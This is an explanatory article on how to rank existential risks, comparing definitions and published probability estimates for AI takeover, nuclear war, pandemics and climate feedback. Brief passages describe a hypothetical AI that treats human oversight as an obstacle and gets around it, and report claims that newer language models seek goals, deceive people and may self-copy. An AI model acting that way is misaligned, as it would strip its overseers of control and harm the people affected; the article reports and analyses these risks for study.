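# How to rank existential risks: AI takeover, runaway climate feedback, arms races and other abrupt catastrophes

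## What is an existential risk, and what is a ranking of them for?

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also existential risks, but humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that they will not end it in the next hundred. The man-made dangers have no such track record. Novelists were writing about the last man on Earth by the early nineteenth century, but Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date academic research on existential risk to the last two decades.

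The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of what that life could become. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*), and an existential risk as one that threatens such a catastrophe. Neither writer means that only humans count, and Bostrom says that if our descendants evolved into a different species, that need not be a catastrophe.

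### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome: humans go extinct, civilisation collapses, or civilisation survives in a terrible form.

Even extinction, which looks like the simple case, is an existential catastrophe only if it is premature. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

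An unrecoverable collapse leaves survivors who never rebuild. Greaves' example is a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence, with advanced technology never re-emerging. Bostrom thinks anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent needs to explain what would stop people from rebuilding, since one might expect them to do so even after a complete collapse.

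In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose for good the power to steer their own future, whether to AI systems or to a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Ord calls the worst versions an unrecoverable dystopia. Milder versions are harder to classify. A permanent ruler who governed well would still have disempowered everyone, and whether that counts as existential depends on how much of the future's value has been lost. Greaves also points out that people living under such a regime could not be certain it was permanent. Greaves leans towards a definition based on prospects, though for a different reason. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, meaning the average over the ways things might go, weighted by their probabilities. A definition based on outcomes would instead count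 any event that in fact leads to the loss of a large part of the future's value. Helping somebody across the road could then be an existential catastrophe if it happened to set off an unforeseeable chain of events that ended in a permanent tyranny a century later, which Greaves finds arguably a little strange.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that stops short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that the related term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at more than 10% of people dying within five years, which is high enough to exclude the 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. A collapse of civilisation would easily meet that threshold, but it is existential only if it is both global and irreversible.

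### Parfit's last one per cent

Disasters just short of existential would already be worse than anything in history. The standard reason for still drawing the line there comes from a thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit supposes that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

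Parfit argues that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million, about a hundredth as many. His reason is that extinction would end civilisation, which survivors of the 99% war could continue. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

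The comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. If they do not, that war is an existential catastrophe too, and the difference between the two wars is much smaller. Where nuclear war ranks therefore depends a good deal on how likely recovery is.

It also depends on a moral view that many people reject. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would readily agree with Parfit, but Greaves lists some people who might not. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and it is unclear whom the absence of future generations harms. People who think preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness may not find extinction bad on balance, and a few writers think other species would be better off without us. Such people can still have a use for the wider concept, because a permanent tyranny is terrible on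 nearly anyone's view.

### An outcome, a process and a condition

Three dangers serve as running cases in what follows, and they are different kinds of thing.

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's scenario, developers build a system that plans better than any human but does not share human goals. It treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets around it, and it might then remake the environment without regard for who lives there. Even such a takeover is not existential by definition. Greaves observes that a takeover, even one in which humans died out, might leave much of the future's value intact if the AI went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives.

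Runaway climate feedback is a physical process in which warming keeps causing more warming. Thawing permafrost, for example, may release methane, which warms the air and thaws more permafrost. (The runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans boil away, is a different process.) The feedback could stop at a level that is damaging but not catastrophic, or it could become a global catastrophe. To be existential, it would have to do lasting damage on a vast scale, as in Greaves' example of a climate that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

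In an arms race, states or companies hurry to build a weapon or technology before their rivals do, and cut corners on safety. An arms race is a risk factor, which means it makes several catastrophes more likely without being one itself.

Putting all three on one list can lead to double counting. For example, if an arms race between two governments ends in an AI takeover, a ranking might count that one catastrophe under both headings.

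### Expected loss

Expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss, is the usual way to combine how likely a danger is with how bad it would be. A 1% chance of losing 10 billion years of healthy life and a 10% chance of losing 1 billion both come to an expected loss of 100 million years, so they rank equally on this measure.

Bostrom applies the same multiplication to extinction. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at any one time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, the expected gain is 10^16 × 10^-8, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom treats this estimate as conservative because it leaves out settlement of other planets and minds that run on computers.

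The multiplier is the same for every existential risk, so any danger with even a slight claim to be existential ranks above every ordinary problem. It therefore matters a great deal who decides which dangers go on the list, and how. Bostrom's own rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad and compares only their probabilities.

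### Three questions, three orders

People who rank existential risks may want to know which is most likely to ruin the future, or which would do the most harm if it happened. Or they may have money or working years to spend and want to know where more effort would achieve the most. Economists call this marginal value, the good that one more unit of money or work would do. A single ranking often won't answer all three questions.

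The three dangers in this example are hypothetical. The first is a famine, caused by the permanent loss of farmland, that would leave every future generation with fewer people. The second is a plague that would kill everyone, and the third is a world dictatorship that would last forever.

| | Chance this century | Share of the future's value lost if it happens | Expected loss | Cut in the chance from $1 billion more | Expected loss averted by that $1 billion |
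|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 10% | 60% | 6% | 0.05 points | 0.03% |
| Plague | 7% | 100% | 7% | 0.01 points | 0.01% |
| Dictatorship | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.1 points | 0.08% |

The famine ranks first by likelihood, followed by the plague and the dictatorship. The plague ranks first by harm, followed by the dictatorship and the famine. The dictatorship ranks first by the value of the next billion dollars, followed by the famine and the plague. Expected loss gives a fourth order, with the plague slightly ahead of the famine and the dictatorship far behind.

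The dictatorship is the least likely of the three and has by far the smallest expected loss, yet it is the best place to spend the money. This is perhaps because hardly anybody works on it, so cheap precautions are still available, whereas governments have already paid for the obvious defences against plague. A claim such as "AI is a bigger risk than climate change" is therefore incomplete. Someone could accept it as a statement about probability and still consistently give the next dollar to climate work.

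### Period, threshold and point of view

Even someone who has settled on one question needs to fix a few more things before the answer means much.

One is the period the ranking covers. The invented probabilities are for a full century. If the danger of dictatorship falls mostly in the next ten years, while the farmland takes eighty years to fail, a ranking for the coming decade puts the dictatorship above the famine.

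The threshold affects the ranking just as much. Greaves' definition requires the loss of "a large fraction" of the future's expected value. Greaves admits that the cut-off is arbitrary, and that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. All three invented dangers are existential if the cut-off is 50%, and the famine ranks first because it is the most likely, but only the plague qualifies if the cut-off is 90%.

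Bostrom says that nobody can judge how serious a risk is without first choosing a standard of value. He states the standard behind the large numbers above: lives have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. Someone who cares only about people now alive would rate the famine as much less serious, since most of its victims are unborn. Someone who cares most about suffering might rank the dictatorship above the plague.

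One published ranking shows how much these choices affect the result. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to human health. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission judged two of them to have "extinction potential": nuclear war with the famine that would follow, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The list has no separate entry for AI takeover. Obesity has the largest avoidable burden, at 23.1 billion years of healthy life by 2100. The figures are about 9.4 billion for nuclear war and 10.4 billion for malicious AI, according to *Existential Risks*, an overview by GLOBAÏA, a group that makes scientific visualisations.

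Obesity can outrank human extinction here because the commission set out to measure the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes its co-chair, Natalia Kanem, calling this definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive". The count also stops at 2100, so the deaths of Parfit's last one per cent add almost nothing to the total. If the count used Bostrom's 10^18 years of life instead, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected trillion years, more than forty times the obesity figure. The commission's own panel of philosophers thought 2100 too short a horizon, and GLOBAÏA quotes its warning that the numbers "should not be read as placing these threats low among priorities".

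The commission's measure comes closest to answering the question about effort because it leaves out harm that nobody could prevent. For each threat, it subtracts the expected harm in the best plausible future from the expected harm in the worst. But this gives the total preventable harm, not the marginal value of more effort. A health minister with one more billion to spend needs to know how much harm that billion would prevent. It may prevent more when spent on a threat with less preventable harm, if that harm is cheaper to prevent.

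## How likely do forecasters and experts think each catastrophe is?

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. The published probabilities are judgements, and for AI alone they range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. People were answering different questions, which explains some of that spread but not all of it.

### Ord's table

The best-known estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*, which cover the hundred years after the book came out. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. The highest individual risk is from unaligned AI, roughly AI that does not share human values, at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, such as biodiversity loss, are each at 1 in 1,000.

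Ord's table also puts the risk from unforeseen man-made dangers at 1 in 30, and the risk from a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology at 1 in 50. Together they add up to about 5%, more than fifty times the figure for nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a blog post about the table, describes both as surprisingly high compared with the others.

Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate were three times too high and those for nuclear war and climate change three times too low, the risk from AI would still be more than ten times the risk from either (about 3.3% against 0.3%). Engineered pandemics could rank above AI, though. Ord also assumed that humanity would make a serious effort to reduce the risks, and thought the total would be about twice as high without one. It is unclear whether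 the 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" is the chance of a takeover or of any existential catastrophe that AI brings about, because Ord mostly discusses AI systems seizing control but also mentions a slow handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed the four best-known risks but gave no new numbers. He had rounded his earlier estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. He said climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He said nuclear risk had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction.

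The outlook for pandemics and AI was mixed. One of the hopeful points about AI was that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, do not inherently pursue goals. But in a November 2025 interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said that newer training methods had led to language models that seek goals and sometimes deceive people.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's numbers are one person's. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, set out to collect numbers from many people under stricter conditions. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked. (The summary swaps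 the two head counts, but 88 superforecasters answered its questions on AI.)

From June to October the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for good arguments. They couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so for long-range questions they asked each person to predict the other participants' answers and scored those predictions.

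The questions had two thresholds. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. These are the superforecasters' median answers for nuclear war and AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
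| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters rated nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by then. The order also depends on the date, since they rated nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030.

Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of why the threshold matters. On these numbers, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. *The Extinction Tournament*, a review of the results on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts and probably any nuclear winter. Some forecasters similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions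 of people in remote places. Others replied that remoteness would not protect people if an AI used up resources they need or made the Earth uninhabitable for reasons of its own.

AI ranks first at both thresholds in the specialists' estimates. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Nuclear experts gave nuclear war about 8% and 0.55%. The estimate for AI is therefore one and a half times the estimate for nuclear war at the catastrophe threshold and more than five times at the extinction threshold. This ranking is weaker than the superforecasters' because it compares estimates from two different groups, each rating the danger it studies.

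Superforecasters rank engineered pathogens lower, at 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. The organisers asked about them only in a separate survey afterwards, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The superforecasters' list has no figure for man-made climate change, so of these sources, only Ord estimates its risk alongside the other dangers, at 1 in 1,000.

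The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave 20% and 6%.

### Newer surveys of AI experts

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the survey regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

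In May and June 2026 the organisers reused the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

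The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow, so AI's place in this group's ranking depends heavily on the speed of progress. Some of the forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. That reasoning again risks counting the same catastrophe under both AI and another cause.

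A February 2026 survey produced much higher estimates. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, although AI was the main subject of the meeting.

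*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI risks using a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm the risks in their own field would do by late 2030 if companies and governments added no new precautions.

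Five risks came out as most severe. Their chances of causing a catastrophe were:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying: 21.5%
- cyberattacks and weapons: 21.0%
- the centralisation of power: 18.0%
- competitive dynamics, which is the study's term for an AI race: 16.6%
- false information: 12.8%

The order within this group means little, because the five average severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale and the margins of error on the percentages overlap.

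AI takeover has no entry of its own in the study. It could fall under dangerous capabilities or under misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). The experts put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at about 17%. The AI race has its own entry, although it is a risk factor. Eighteen of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so their probabilities sum to more than 180%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe happening, and they warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated.

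The experts thought "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions would cut the figure to 7% for the AI race and 9% for misalignment. The figures for dangerous capabilities and weapons would each still be 12%.

### Christiano's warning and other individual estimates

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the lecture's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and even an American president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

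A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel asked Christiano how likely a takeover was in the next six to twelve months. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk significantly higher if AI developers raced ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) within a year if development does not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a three-year estimate near 50% if the AI companies take no proactive steps.

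Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that Christiano had changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several other prominent people's estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, Elon Musk says about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, says between 10% and 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, won't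 give a number but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These figures are hard to use in a ranking. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, and the quoted numbers often don't specify a time period. LeCun's answer is vaguer than the rest, but it is the only one that compares two dangers.

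### The estimates side by side

The main estimates differ in period, threshold and sample as well as in size.

| Who gave the estimate | When | Period | What counts | AI | Nuclear war | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people die within 5 years | 2.13% | 4% | 9% |
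| Tournament experts | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people die within 5 years | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 0.074% | 1% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.55% | 6% |
| 272 Delphi experts | Late 2025 | To late 2030 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable social harm | 21.5% for the likeliest of 24 risks | – | – |
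| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | To 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people die within 5 years | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | 15% if progress is rapid |
| Christiano | November 2026 | 1 year | AI takeover | About 10% | – | – |

### Gaps that come from the question or the sample

The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The tournament's AI experts gave AI a 0.35% chance by 2030, about sixty times lower. Both estimates can be right because the tournament's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold is one million deaths or a financial loss, even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues give this difference as one reason the two sets of figures are hard to compare. In the LEAP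 survey, a $100 billion loss counts only as a "major harm event". The median expert in that survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event at least that costly, or one that killed 50 people, by 2050.

The safety leaders' 25% is high partly because it includes disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So respondents answering the same question were estimating somewhat different things. They had also already chosen to work on these dangers, and one critic in the field complained that the organisers had invited a group with similar views. The median therefore reflects what that community believes and is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

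The tournament also had selection effects. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

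This makes it risky to compare the AI experts of 2022 with those of 2026. Experts may not have become less worried, even though the LEAP experts' 10% is lower than the tournament's 12% and assumes rapid progress. Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question, and LEAP draws on a wider mix of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

### Where people really disagree

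Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and different definitions don't fully explain why he is more pessimistic than the superforecasters. He counts permanent collapse as well as extinction, and his period runs twenty years longer. But his figure is about four times the superforecasters' chance that an engineered pathogen kills even a tenth of humanity, and an existential pandemic would almost certainly kill far more than that. Ord and the superforecasters hardly differ on nuclear war, at 0.1% and 0.074%.

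The same test is less decisive for AI, because a takeover need not kill anyone. Still, Christiano's 10% is hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts' 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which already assumes rapid progress. If only a third of takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, Christiano's figure would imply a 3% chance in a single year. Part of the gap may be because the LEAP experts answered months before the mathematical results that impressed Christiano. But there is also a long-standing disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all economically useful mental work, in 2050. The safety leaders' median was 2033, even though their definition included physical jobs, which several of them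 said had made their dates later. The LEAP definition is stricter about quality, since the AI must outperform about nine in ten professionals, but looser about cost, since the AI can cost up to five times as much as a human. The stricter quality requirement seems unlikely to explain a seventeen-year difference.

The clearest real disagreement is between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters over AI. Although both groups answered the same questions about the same period, the experts' estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times higher. Four months of debate, with financial rewards for persuading others, did little to close the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The people most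 worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so little of the disagreement could be checked soon.

Part of the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Hadshar reports that participants in a survey after the tournament were told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 6%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' figure rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%, so the superforecasters apparently expect the danger to develop more slowly. Some of the LEAP forecasters gave a reason for expecting this, which is that smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

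A follow-up project in 2023 found the same pattern with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. By the end, the worried group's median for an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also gives medians for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. These were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The two groups might therefore rank AI similarly over the next thousand years, even though they would rank it very differently for this century.

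## How far can such probabilities be trusted?

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can count afterwards how often it rained on such days, but nobody can do this for a 10% chance of human extinction. People can still check how somebody arrived at the number. Some researchers start from how long humanity has already survived and others extrapolate from smaller disasters, but for AI nearly everyone relies on judgement.

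### Survival records

The most reliable numbers are for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be, given how long humans have survived. It assumes a constant yearly chance of extinction, μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a 1 in 87,000 chance of dying out each year would last that long only about 10% of the time, and one with a 1 in 14,000 chance would do so about one time in a million. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

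If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the 10% test gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. This ceiling covers all natural causes, including any nobody has thought of. Fossils broadly support it. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, which suggests that the real rate could be close to the ceiling. But our ancestors probably wiped out some of those species, so the natural rate may be lower than the fossils suggest.

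ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that the estimate ignores how old threats interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter that small bands of hunter-gatherers survived might do far more damage to eight billion people who depend on harvests, power grids and trade. The objection is strongest for collapse, since there was no civilisation to collapse for nearly all of those two million years. It is weaker for extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

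The survival record can't be used to limit estimates of the danger from nuclear weapons or AI, because our ancestors never faced them. For a rough comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. Assuming, only for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

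### Nobody is left to record an extinction

Even if extinction had been very likely, anyone alive to study history would find that humans had survived. Researchers call this an observation selection effect, and it could make the past look safer than it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this selection effect matters. Suppose natural disasters wipe out a species after 1,000 years on average, while developing science takes a million years on average. Nearly all such species die out first. The few that do develop science typically do so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists look back on a short history. Humanity is unlikely to be one of these species because its history spans at least 200,000 years. In the simplest model, correcting for the effect raises the ceiling on natural extinction risk by less than a factor of two.

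This depends on science being able to develop early. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world, so its survival would not be evidence of safety. The paper argues that this is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

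The effect is weaker for disasters that leave many survivors. Many people would survive a nuclear war to record it, so the lack of one since 1945 is real evidence, though not much. But short records can mislead for another reason. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid impact with a 0.4% chance each year. A century of records would probably contain no impact, and an analyst who counted only impacts would underestimate the danger. Counting near misses as well would give a better estimate.

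### Extrapolating from past death tolls

Small wars are common and large ones are rare, so a researcher can fit a curve to the sizes of past wars and extend it to a war that kills everybody. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) did this for conflicts from 1400 to 2000, measuring deaths as a share of the world's population. An earlier analysis, which fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to wars from 1816 to 2014, gave an astronomically low yearly chance of extinction. Grilo's separate calculation for nuclear war gave about 6 in a trillion a year. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% by 2100 is equivalent to roughly 1 in 100,000 a year, more than a million times higher.

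The method has no data on the deadliest wars, where data matter most. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so the estimates for wars that kill between 3% and 100% depend on the shape of the curve. The record also starts in 1400, and most of the armies in it had no nuclear weapons. A defender of the low figures can reply that a war would probably stop long before the last people died, which is a good point. They can also reply that six centuries of war are better evidence than speculation about an unprecedented one, but that is true only if a nuclear war would resemble earlier wars, which is in doubt.

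Researchers who share a model can also reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic. Both combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Forecasters have hardly any data from which to extrapolate the risk from AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe current AI, whereas the worry is about later systems. Climate researchers have much better models, but Beard and colleagues note that most of these models, including those behind the UN climate panel's reports, were not built for catastrophes. When such a model produces an extreme result, researchers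 argue over whether it reflects a real danger or a fault in the model.

### Expert judgement

Where there is neither a record nor a trend, people ask experts. In the review by Beard and colleagues, 45% of the 66 sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That included every source on AI. The authors rated each method informally, and these are some of their ratings:

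| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low |

Adapting a large model is rated highest but needs a good model to start from. In prediction markets, people bet on outcomes, but nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction.

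Delphi studies are one form of structured questioning. The review describes how the researcher David Manheim questioned infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they tended to reject the idea. Manheim then asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and had them think through what such a disease would have to be like. Only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health services would always stop it in time. The rest gave usable answers and agreed reasonably well. So a very low number from an expert may only mean that the expert hasn't thought about the question for long.

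More careful questioning doesn't supply the missing evidence, however. In Bayesian reasoning, people start with a prior, an initial probability, and revise it as evidence comes in. People with different priors end up close together if there is plenty of evidence, but here there is very little, so each person's answer stays close to their prior.

### The 2025 check of the tournament forecasts

Some of the 2022 tournament's forecasts now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four were about AI, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

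| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only weak evidence that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are also more accurate. All four surprises have much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They also concern what AI can do, and a person can expect very capable AI without expecting it to kill anyone.

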